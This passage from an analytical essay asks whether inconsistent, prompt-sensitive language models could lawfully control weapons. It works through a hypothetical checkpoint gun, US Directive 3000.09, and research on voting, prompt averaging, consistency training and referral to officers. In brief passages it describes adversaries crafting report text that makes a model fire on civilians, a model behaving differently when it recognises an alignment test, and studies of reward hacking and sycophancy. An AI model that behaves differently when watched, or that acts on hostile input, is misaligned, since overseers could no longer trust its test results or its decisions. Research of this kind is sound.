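Suppose a captain switches on a gun that a language model controls and leaves it running. The captain then makes no decision about individual targets. To be responsible for the attacks in more than name, the captain has to know beforehand what the gun will fire at, where it can fire, how long it will stay active, and when it will stop or ask a person.

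The limits on place and time needn't depend on the model. A metal stop can keep the barrel from turning towards a village, and a timer can cut the power at midnight. Such limits also reduce the harm from mistakes. In the earlier example, with 200 harmless vehicles a day and an error rate of 1%, the gun has an 87% chance of firing on at least one in a full day, but only about a 15% chance in two hours.

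The gun's targets do depend on the model. Like the legal reviewer, the captain needs to know when the model fails as well as how often. Suppose the model makes all its mistakes on the 20 vehicles a day that arrive at dusk. It is wrong about 10% of those and never wrong about the other 180, so its overall error rate is still 1%. An officer who always decides correctly has time to take over for those 20.

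| What the captain knows | Vehicles the officer takes over | Wrongful attacks expected per day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 2.0 |
| The model is wrong 1% of the time | 20 chosen at random | 1.8 |
| The model is wrong only at dusk | The 20 that arrive at dusk | 0 |

If unidentified phrases in the soldiers' reports trigger the mistakes instead, the captain can do no better than the middle row, even though every mistake has a definite cause. Prompt sensitivity can therefore make a weapon harder to command without raising its failure rate.

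In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. If so, a captain who knows only how often the system fails will answer for mistakes that could have been prevented only by switching off the gun.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

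The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that that phrase requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The captain's decision to switch on the gun might be enough. The primer also notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The official who spoke to NOTUS added to this confusion by saying that the directive keeps a human operator in the loop. The directive contains no such general rule, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that engage targets without further human action.

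### What a prompt-sensitive model would have to show

The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions. This is the closest it comes to requiring predictability, because someone must have anticipated what the weapon will do. For the checkpoint gun, testers would need reports written by real soldiers, several wordings of each report, and many runs of each wording. They would also have to compare individual decisions, not only averages.

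The weapon must also function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers would therefore have to search, as an enemy would, for text that makes the model fire on a farmer or let a bomb through. The word "practicable" limits this search, because an enemy can easily phone the soldiers with a false tip that ends up in a report but probably can't edit the model's standing instructions.

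The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A timer and a metal stop can enforce the limits on time and area, but the model itself has to flag cases it can't handle, which at the checkpoint it does by answering "refer to a human". That answer may be as sensitive to wording as "uncertain" was in the advice scenarios of Zhang and colleagues, so testers would have to count changes to and from "refer" as well. With 13 seconds to decide, referring the decision to a human may in practice let the truck through.

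A weapon must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims, and says this does not mean never engaging. A model that always answered "hold" would therefore be consistent but still fall short. Variation between "hold" and "refer" might not count as a failure if both were acceptable for the truck, but variation that sometimes produced "engage" for a farmer would.

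The directive gives no figure for acceptable risk or reliability. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for both, and it ties the standard of testing to the harm that an unintended engagement could do. It does not rule out a model for being prompt-sensitive, and approval would depend on the thresholds officials set.

Operators and commanders must understand the system's capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions. This may be the hardest requirement to meet with a language model. Instructors can teach soldiers that wording can change the model's answers, but they can't teach which wordings are dangerous unless testers have identified them. A fixed report form would make the training much easier.

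The directive also calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Exact replay would help with auditing. Explanation is harder, because a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to the cause of its decision, as experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest.

After the first operational tests, any further change to the system requires suitable testing to ensure that critical safety features still work. Before fielding, officials must also verify that someone is monitoring for changes in the surroundings, in the weapon's use and in its "data inputs". Data inputs matter a great deal for language models, and they can change in ways that few people would see as a reason to retest a weapon. For example, if a new unit takes over the checkpoint and its sergeants write longer reports, the data inputs have changed, even though the gun, the road and the model are the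 same.

### Who approves, and who can skip the review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries, both before formal development and before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Switching to another company's language model would probably require a new review, but it is less clear whether rewriting the model's standing instructions would.

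The checkpoint gun might not need this senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that select "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, to defend a staffed installation against attacks that leave little time to respond. If a soldier could override the gun, a developer could claim the exemption by arguing that a car bomb is equipment and that 13 seconds is little time to respond. The obvious objection is that this truck has two people in it and that the model is really judging the driver's intentions. Even if the developer won that argument, the testing requirements would still apply.

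The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress now requires notice of any such waiver and an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The public therefore can't tell how much confidence officials have treated as "sufficient".

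The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover a planning platform such as Maven. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out and prioritising targets, but only within a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which runs the sequence from finding a target to striking it should itself count as a weapon system. On that view, a model that ranks targets would need realistic testing before any officer relied on its list.

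### The revision and the GAO's findings

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In late July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described an update as still to come. No sign of a new version had turned up by early December, though one may exist. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but it need not tell the public.

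The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version might contain. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", a list that doesn't include predictability. The White House defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining "a level of performance" in a variety of circumstances, including some outside the intended ones. A model could meet the definition of robustness on average while reversing many individual decisions.

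The White House memorandum calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would directly help consistency by prohibiting silent updates. But the memorandum also calls for the rapid adoption of the most advanced models from several suppliers, which would leave testers less time for each.

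A draft of the 2027 US defence bill would write the policy's requirement of appropriate human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The requirement would then be harder to remove, but its wording would be no more precise.

Developers may not follow such policies closely. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their projects in an operational environment. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone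 would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

These figures don't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo whose tenets aren't binding, and the ten projects included tools for surveillance and decision-making as well as weapons. Some were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. Ten projects are also too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department. The answers about monitoring are still troubling, because a model that changes its decisions when its inputs change can pass every test before deployment and fail afterwards, and only monitoring would reveal the failure.

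The office that manages education on the guidelines is also understaffed, having filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's two recommendations, to set out responsibilities more clearly and to address the understaffing, but had not carried them out by 22 October, according to NPR. An earlier GAO report, covered in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), found that the department's testing policies did not fully match leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. Both practices matter more for a model whose faults are hard to predict.

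### What allies require

The reliability principle in NATO's 2021 AI strategy is almost the same as the Pentagon's: AI applications should have explicit, well-defined uses, and testing should cover those uses over the application's whole life. How much testing a language model needs under this principle depends on how the developer defines the use. Even a use as specific as "deciding whether to fire on vehicles at a checkpoint" leaves open how soldiers will describe the vehicles. If the definition also specified a fixed form for those descriptions, in one language, testers would have a much smaller range of prompts to cover.

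Australia's coalition partners have formulated their policies on human involvement in three different ways, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Two allied armies at the same checkpoint could therefore disagree about whether they may switch on the same gun.

### The case against generative models in weapons

Some critics would keep generative AI out of weapons altogether for now. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Cummings (2026) calls it "highly unsuitable" for them. Cummings argues that weapons need precision and predictability, but generative AI can introduce uncontrolled non-determinism and lacks reliable reasoning, spatial awareness and the ability to check its own work.

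Non-determinism is the weakest part of this case, because an armed force that runs its own copy of a model can remove most of it. Doing so doesn't make the model less sensitive to wording, however. The comparison with self-driving cars is more persuasive. Cummings warns of latent failure modes, faults that stay hidden until a system operates in real conditions, and considers it potentially catastrophic to test AI weapons only in simulation. An unidentified wording that changes a model's recommendation from "hold" to "engage" is this kind of fault.

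A car company can look for hidden faults by driving on real roads with a person ready to take over. An army could do something similar at the checkpoint by letting the model answer while the soldiers decide and the gun stays disconnected. If the model answered "engage" for a truck that the soldiers let through and that proved harmless, testers would have found an error without anyone being hurt. Car bombs are too rare for this method to show how often the model would miss one, so testers would still need simulation to measure that.

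Cummings judges generative AI harshly but prefers strict governance and testing to an outright ban on AI in weapons, because the technology has so many civilian uses. Cummings's recommendations include physical test ranges and shared international methods of evaluation. The White House also wants an AI test range for national security, if Congress funds it.

Anthropic took a comparable position on its own product, arguing in its dispute with the Pentagon that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Its claim was about reliability in general, not run-to-run variation specifically, and it left open whether later models might be good enough. The claim deserves some weight because suppliers seldom argue that their product is unfit for a customer's purpose. But Anthropic was also defending its right to set terms for that customer, so its statement cannot replace test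 results.

The two sides may not have meant the same thing by "fully autonomous". Tan argues that people in these debates don't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Under the directive, a gun that fires on its own counts as autonomous even if a soldier is watching and can override it, but many people would call it "fully autonomous" only if nobody were watching.

Former officials told Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, that the memorandum is a response to that dispute. Under the memorandum, no company may be able to block the use of AI that the armed forces rely on, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. This gives the government the final say on whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon. It also removes a check, because a supplier that has seen its model fail in its own tests can warn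 the Pentagon but can't withhold the model.

### The case for wider use

Officials who want more autonomy in weapons argue that delay is risky, but they rarely claim that language models are consistent. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a January speech reported by NPR, called military AI a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The White House says competitors already use AI and autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior defence officials have also stated that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

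Competition makes delay more damaging, but it doesn't make a model more reliable, and an army gains no advantage over its rivals from a gun that its own captains are afraid to switch on. The argument from competition is strongest where the alternative is to lose soldiers or a battle. It is much weaker at a checkpoint on an ordinary road, where most of the people the gun could fire on are civilians.

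An enemy that jams radio signals can cut off a weapon from its operator, and the weapon must then act alone or do nothing. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that this risk makes autonomous weapons increasingly critical for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific. It also argues that people exercise their judgment when they authorise force, before they deploy the weapon, and that even conventional weapons lack continuous human oversight.

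The second point is true but proves less than it seems to, because gunners who can't recall a shell have already chosen where it will land. A language model that selects targets makes that choice after the commander has given authorisation, using a report written in the meantime. Jamming causes a further problem, because a weapon cut off from its operator can't receive input, and the directive then requires it to end the engagement. The weapon must also run its model on board, probably in the kind of compressed form that did badly in the tests by Li and colleagues.

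Speed is the most obvious advantage of autonomy at the checkpoint, since 13 seconds is very little time for a person. This too is a better argument for autonomy in general than for language models. The small models that Li and colleagues tested were too slow for the checkpoint, and models built for speed may be more sensitive to the order of their options.

The US government also argued in a 2018 paper, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, that automated target identification and selection can make strikes on military targets more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. That is plausible for some weapons. A model might, for example, notice a child in the back of a truck whom a frightened soldier would miss. But the claim is about average accuracy, and a commander would still need to know when the model was likely to be wrong.

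The most convincing case for wider use involves tightly bounded tasks. The directive already treats some homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew follow procedures to maximise the chance that the missile's sensor will detect only the targets they selected. The crew can't foresee every calculation inside the missile, but they can arrange for it to have nothing else to hit. A captain using a language model could try to do the same by closing a road and setting a timer. The road would have to stay closed, though, because the model's answers about a family that drove past the roadblock would be as hard to predict as before.

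Hegseth may be right that delay is the greater risk for some of these tasks. To show that this is true at the checkpoint, the Pentagon would need to know how often the model would fire on the wrong vehicles and how many soldiers would die without it. The Pentagon is unlikely to get that error rate from projects whose own officials don't know whether anyone will monitor them after deployment.

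## Whether the variation can be reduced or bounded well enough

Engineers have several ways to make a language model's decisions steadier, each of which addresses a different source of variation. If they applied all of them to a checkpoint model, it would be far more consistent than the models in the war and nuclear experiments. Whether it would be consistent enough depends on what variation remains and whether testers can reliably bound it.

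### Templates, frozen models and repeatable arithmetic

A fixed report form removes the variation that comes from soldiers wording and formatting reports differently. If every report has the same fields and a radar fills in the speed, one checkpoint can't send "VEHICLE - pickup" while another sends "Vehicle: pickup". The form also fixes the language and the order of the options.

The choice of form is partly arbitrary, though. A form that lists "engage" first might make the model fire on trucks that it would let through if "hold" came first, and it would do so on every run. Using a fixed form is still an improvement, because testers can compare several forms before choosing one, and a constant bias is easier to find than a shifting one. But soldiers still have to use their judgment to fill in the form, and one may tick "driver saw the signal" where another, looking at the same truck, would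 not.

The standing instructions need careful wording too. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variants and linked steadier results to precise technical terms and explicit instructions about what to do. Rewriting prompts to include them cut the variance in performance on programming tasks by up to 40.7%, so more than half of the variance remained even in the best case.

Freezing the model prevents unannounced updates, and running it at a temperature of zero with batch-invariant software makes its answers to the same input repeatable. But even with both measures, changing one word in a report can still change the model's answer.

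### Voting over several runs

An operator can also keep some randomness, run the model several times and take the most common answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and each run is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A majority of five is right if at least three runs are:

$$P = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

If each of five independent runs is right 90% of the time, the chances that exactly three, four or five are right are 0.073, 0.328 and 0.590, so the majority is right about 99.1% of the time. On a case where each run is right only 40% of the time, those chances are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and voting lowers accuracy to about 32%. With 25 runs it would fall to about 15%. Voting makes the result more likely to be the answer the model gives most often, so it raises accuracy on cases the model usually gets right and lowers it on the others.

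A model's average accuracy therefore doesn't show what voting will do. Each of these invented models is right 90% of the time on average over 100 trucks:

| How often the model is right | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|
| 90% of the time on every truck | 99.1% |
| Always on 90 trucks, never on 10 | 90% |
| Always on 85 trucks, a third of the time on 15 | 88.1% |

Real models seem closer to the lower two rows. Even if voting had given the correct answer wherever answers varied, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the triage notes described earlier would have risen only from 66% to 76%.

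In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models answer 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Compared with a single run, a vote over all 64 answers lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because the chance of a right answer rose a great deal on a few questions. A tester who looked only at the average would have approved of the vote. The questions were very hard for these small models, and a stronger model would have fewer questions that it usually gets wrong.

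Repeated runs use separate random draws, but they share the same weights, prompt and facts, so whatever misleads one run tends to mislead the rest. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, expresses this as an effective number of votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the number of runs and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight runs are worth about 2.6 independent votes. More runs help less and less, and even an unlimited number would be worth only $1/\rho$, or about 3.3 votes.

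Voting works better when wrong answers are scattered. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a vote can succeed even if each run is right only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong runs give different answers. They can vary that much on a mathematics problem with a thousand possible answers, but much less at a checkpoint with three. Written reasoning also seems to make wrong answers less varied. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of one model on five tests, with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model reasoned first. On one mathematics test, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model.

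Different models also share errors, so having them vote together may not correct those errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined 15 models by majority vote. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so replacing weak models with strong ones may not make the votes more independent.

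A weapon could use a stricter rule than a majority and fire only if all five runs answer "engage". For the original truck, where the model gives "engage" a probability of 3%, that would happen about once in 41 million times. Almost eliminating the rare stray answer is the best argument for repeated runs in a weapon, though a temperature of zero would do the same. But if the model has misjudged a farmer's truck and gives "engage" a probability of 97%, the gun will still fire 86% of the time. The stricter rule can also stop the weapon from firing at a real threat. If the model gives "engage" a probability of 80% for a real car bomb, all five runs will answer "engage" only a third of the time.

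### Varying the prompt on purpose

To find out whether a model's answer depends on how the prompt is written, operators can vary the prompt and combine the answers. Running an identical prompt five times can't show this.

Averaging can eliminate the effect of option order when the list is short. Three options have only six possible orders, and if the software averages the model's probabilities over all six, the original order can't affect the result. But the 19 options in the Taiwan wargame have more than 100 quadrillion orders, so operators would have to average over just a few.

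Averaging over a few orders removes only part of the effect. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) gave two small models 1,200 multiple-choice questions. Changing the order changed the answer of the larger model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, 27.7% of the time. Averaging over four orders raised accuracy by 3.8 points, but the result still differed from the average of four other orders on 15.3% of questions. They also simulated compression, which matters for equipment in the field. Storing each weight in six bits instead of 16 did not reduce accuracy, and running four orders at six bits took only about 1.6 times the memory traffic of one run at 16 bits. At four bits, the larger model lost 5.6 points of accuracy and the smaller one lost 14.3.

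Averaging can also make a model consistently give a wrong answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 models and combined the results for each order of the options with those for its reverse. This removed about a third of the cases in which the answer depended on the order, but in some of those cases the model then gave the same wrong answer each time. The other common remedy, which estimates how much a model favours each option letter and divides that out, removed almost none of the changes in answer and mainly made them less skewed towards particular letters.

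Varying the prompt across extra runs generally seems to help more than repeating the same prompt. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), models graded texts on a five-point scale. In 8 of 12 comparisons, ten judgments spread evenly over different orders matched human ratings better than ten judgments in one order, and they were not detectably worse in the other four. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that checking proofs with 12 different prompts was more accurate and more consistent than running the best single prompt 12 times. However, *Model Capability Dominates* found no benefit from giving each run a different problem-solving strategy. The results may differ because the proof-checking prompts targeted different kinds of flaw, while the strategies were all ways of reaching the same answer.

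The effect of wording is harder to average out than the effect of option order because nobody can list every way to describe a truck. Suppose that rewording a report typically moves the probability of "engage" up or down by 8 percentage points. If the software averages over 16 independent paraphrases, the typical movement shrinks to 8/√16, or 2 points. With a cut-off of 50%, rewording is then unlikely to change the answer for a truck at 42%, but it could easily change the answer for one at 49%. Averaging reduces the number of close calls, but any rule with a cut-off will still have some.

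The paraphrases also have to be independent, which is difficult at a checkpoint. If software writes all 16 from a sergeant's report that the driver "ignored" the signal, they will probably all imply that the driver saw it. Averaging can remove the effect of the software's rephrasing, but not the effect of the sergeant's wording.

### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can instead train the model to give the same answer however the question is phrased. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, had a model answer each question in several formats, took its most common answer as the target, and trained it to give that answer in all of them. Agreement between formats rose by 11.62% on average across 11 datasets. The model also became more consistent on formats it had not been trained on.

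The gains look smaller under a harder test. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on kinds of task that were not in the training. With every method they tried, the gap between a model's best and worst prompt remained at 40% to 57% of its performance. This gap matters because a commander has more reason to worry about the worst prompt than about average agreement. Two methods designed for consistency often did no better than ordinary training on varied prompts. Sadrieh and Štefánik scored answers mainly by how much their text overlapped with a reference answer, so part of the gap may come from the rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues criticised. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may learn more from the same training.

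Training can also make a model less sensitive to a particular irrelevant cue. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer as they would have if the user had not suggested a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then avoided the suggested answer on 89.2% of questions, up from 86.0%, and Gemma 3 27B did so on 79.5%, up from 67.8%. After training, Gemini still chose the wrong suggestion on about one question in nine.

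This approach requires developers to know which cues are irrelevant. A sergeant's remark that "this one looks wrong" may be a nervous guess, or it may reflect something the sergeant saw that the form has no space for. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore too much.

Consistency training can also strengthen a fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models several bad habits and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, but it usually increased sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong. They suggest that sycophancy survived because it took much the same form every time, whereas reward hacking took many forms. In a version of Llama that had already had ordinary instruction training, the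 average effect on sycophancy was close to zero, so the danger may be modest for finished products. The general risk remains, because a model that treats every trailer as suspicious will do so in every paraphrase, and training it to be consistent does not correct that error.

### Sending disagreements to a person

If the runs give different answers, the software can refer the truck to an officer. This doesn't make the model more consistent, but it prevents some of the inconsistency from determining the outcome.

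How well it works varies greatly between models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 runs per question on the same kind of graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote out its reasoning, its majority answer was wrong on 42% of the questions. Accepting that answer only when at least 80% of the runs agreed would have lowered the error rate to 28%, but left 41% of the questions for a person to answer. For the larger GPT-4.1, which answered without written reasoning, the same rule lowered the error rate only from 52% to 48%, because its runs agreed on most questions whether or not they were right. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, and the questions were extremely hard, but a force still can't assume that a referral rule chosen for one model will suit the next.

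Referral also doesn't correct errors by itself. In Sethi (2026), *Consistency Is Not Correction*, a check based on rewording ranked a small model's right answers above its wrong ones almost perfectly. Yet every task ended as it would have with a single run, and the process took more than four times as many calls. Sethi also notes that withholding answers can't raise the number of right ones. The result therefore depends on the officer, who has to supply the right answers instead. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), like several other studies of referral, treats the human expert as always right, but an officer with 13 seconds and a blurred image will sometimes be wrong.

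A rule outside the model is a safer way to decide when to refer a case to a human than the model's own judgment. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that the threshold for handing over a decision differed by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and by 25 points between two sizes of Qwen3.5. A model update could therefore change how many trucks reach an officer even if the instructions stayed the same.

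Statistical methods can set such an outside rule. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses cases with known answers to find a cut-off that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit. The guarantee weakens if later cases differ from the ones used to set the cut-off.

The right limit depends on how much worse an undetected error is than taking up a person's time. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) makes this comparison for content moderation. If a wrongful attack counts as 1,000 times worse than taking up an officer's attention, the officer should see every "engage" with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. It would be hard to show that any "engage" on an ordinary road was safer than that. For medical triage, *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization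 of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) similarly advises that people review every urgent or emergency label, even when the models agree. At the checkpoint, this would mean letting the model wave trucks through on its own but requiring an officer to approve every shot.

### What a clean test record can show

After engineers have applied these remedies, testers still need to estimate how often the finished system fails. Suppose a failure means answering "engage" for a harmless vehicle, and the true failure rate is $p$. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

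$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in total. If engineers respond to that failure by rewriting the instructions, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

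A checkpoint that sees 200 harmless vehicles a day could feasibly provide 30,000 trials in 150 days, with the model answering while the gun stays disconnected. But an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean a wrongful attack about every 50 days. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take the same checkpoint 41 years, or 100 similar checkpoints 150 days.

The trials have to be different cases. If testers run 300 reports 100 times each, they have 30,000 answers but only 300 trucks, so even with no failures, the bound on the share of trucks that the model misjudges is about 1%. Accuracy comparisons are also far less precise than required. On Ku's law-school questions, GPT-5's accuracy under three different prompts differed by no more than 2 percentage points, which is good evidence of stability on an exam, but 2 points is 200 times as large as 1 in 10,000.

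The bound also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Suppose the system passes 30,000 trials, and then a new unit starts sending reports with phrases that never appeared in those trials. If 5% of all reports now contain such phrases and the model fails on 1% of those reports, the overall failure rate is at least 5 in 10,000, five times the supposed maximum. An enemy who searched for phrases that cause failures could raise the rate much further, no matter how many ordinary trials the system had passed.

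A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. For example, willingness to start a war changed when Chupilkin added one sentence about alignment testing. In that case, 30,000 clean trials show only how the model behaves in tests. Running it at a real checkpoint with the gun disconnected addresses this well, provided that the prompts are identical to those it will receive later, because the model then cannot tell the test from real use.

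Each new model needs a new set of trials and usually a new legal review. If the Pentagon applied its 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models to this weapon, the checkpoint could complete only 6,000 trials before the model was replaced. If there were no failures, we could conclude only that the failure rate was below 1 in 2,000, which still allows for a wrongful attack every ten days.

### How a narrow system could pass a weapons review

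The case for approval is strongest when a system is so limited that testers can try every possible input instead of estimating its failures from a sample. Suppose the army closes the road and replaces written reports with a form that sensors fill in. The form has ten bands for distance, ten for speed, and six tick boxes, such as "warning light flashed" and "vehicle slowed", so it can be filled in 10 × 10 × 2⁶ = 6,400 ways. Engineers freeze the model, make its arithmetic repeatable, and run it on every completed form with the options in all six orders. At 20 seconds per run, one machine could finish the 38,400 runs in about nine days.

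The army would then have a complete list of the model's answers. Lawyers could read every line that ends in "engage" and change any they thought wrong. The gun would use the answers on the list, so untested wording and random draws couldn't affect its decisions, and it wouldn't matter whether the model had recognised a test. A commander would know beforehand which combinations of distance, speed and behaviour would cause the gun to fire.

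A reviewer would have good reason to treat this like other weapons that respond to sensors. Buchan accepts conditional approval of an autonomous vehicle that works well only in good weather, and a closed road is a clearer condition than the weather. The list would also fit the Pentagon's requirement that a weapon should function as anticipated, since someone could actually have anticipated each answer. The remaining dangers would be a faulty sensor, a truck that should never have been on the road, and facts for which the form has no box. These can be serious, but they aren't inconsistency in a language model. (The ICRC's proposed limit on targets would still rule the weapon out.)

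The third premise of the argument from inconsistency, that the variation is too large and nobody can bound it well enough, is false for some systems that use a language model. Engineers can eliminate the variation if they restrict the input enough.

### What the restrictions take away

The obvious objection is that this system no longer needs a language model. Once the list exists, a few lines of ordinary software can look up the answer faster and at almost no cost. The lawyers could probably have written most of the list themselves as a rule, such as "engage only if the vehicle is within 100 metres, has not slowed, and has passed two warnings".

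The appeal of a language model was that it can use information nobody planned for. It might read that the passenger is waving a white cloth, that the driver is slumped over the wheel, or that a wedding party is due on the road that evening. Boulanin's hope that such a model might recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier depends on the same ability. None of this information fits in six boxes, and it includes much of what separates a lawful attack from an unlawful one. A system that can't receive it will be consistent, but it will judge a truck the same way whether or not there are children in the back.

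If the army adds one free-text box, exhaustive testing becomes impossible. Twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 can form 10⁶⁰ sequences. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test, so the testers must again rely on a sample and the 3/n rule, with all its assumptions. The model can respond to a report that no one foresaw because its designers never had to specify the response, which is also why the response is unpredictable.

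As a compromise, engineers can have the model fill in the boxes from a written report and let a fixed rule make the decision, much as in the triage system based on nurses' guidelines. How the model fills in the boxes still depends on the report's wording. It may tick a box for "ignored the signal" but not for "has not slowed". But an officer can check a ticked box against the truck more easily than a bare "engage", and investigators can see afterwards which box was wrong.

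A different compromise keeps the free text but limits its effect. The fixed rule would have to call for "engage" first, using only the sensors. The language model would then read everything else known about the truck and could change "engage" to "hold" or "refer", but could never change either of those to "engage". Its inconsistency would still matter, because a change of wording or a false message from an enemy could make it hold fire against a real bomb. But no wording of a report could make the gun fire on a truck that the rule would have spared.

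## Whether human decision-makers are more consistent

Commanders already delegate lethal decisions to people whose judgment varies. A sergeant may fire on a truck at the end of a double shift but let the same truck through in the morning, and two lieutenants may read the same orders differently. Armies accept this variation in soldiers, so defenders of military AI can accuse critics of a double standard when they reject machines for inconsistency. If a machine varies less than soldiers do, rejecting it on those grounds may even lead to more deaths.

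The objection that humans are also inconsistent defeats any argument that inconsistency alone is disqualifying, but it doesn't show that a language model is fit to control a gun. That depends on how much soldiers and models each vary, and on the circumstances surrounding that variation.

### How much people vary

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the problem about a disease and 600 lives that Chandramouli and Gernand later adapted for language models. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% of participants chose it. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, 22% of a second group chose it. This 50-percentage-point gap is within the range of 27 to 79 points for the six models.

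Different people read the two versions, so the result doesn't show how many individuals would have changed their minds. In *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, Mayiwar (2025) had the same people answer both versions. The 1,337 participants were Norwegian financial advisers, local-government and hospital leaders, and other employees. They took more risk under the loss wording in all four experiments. Choosing for a client or colleague instead of themselves made no consistent difference.

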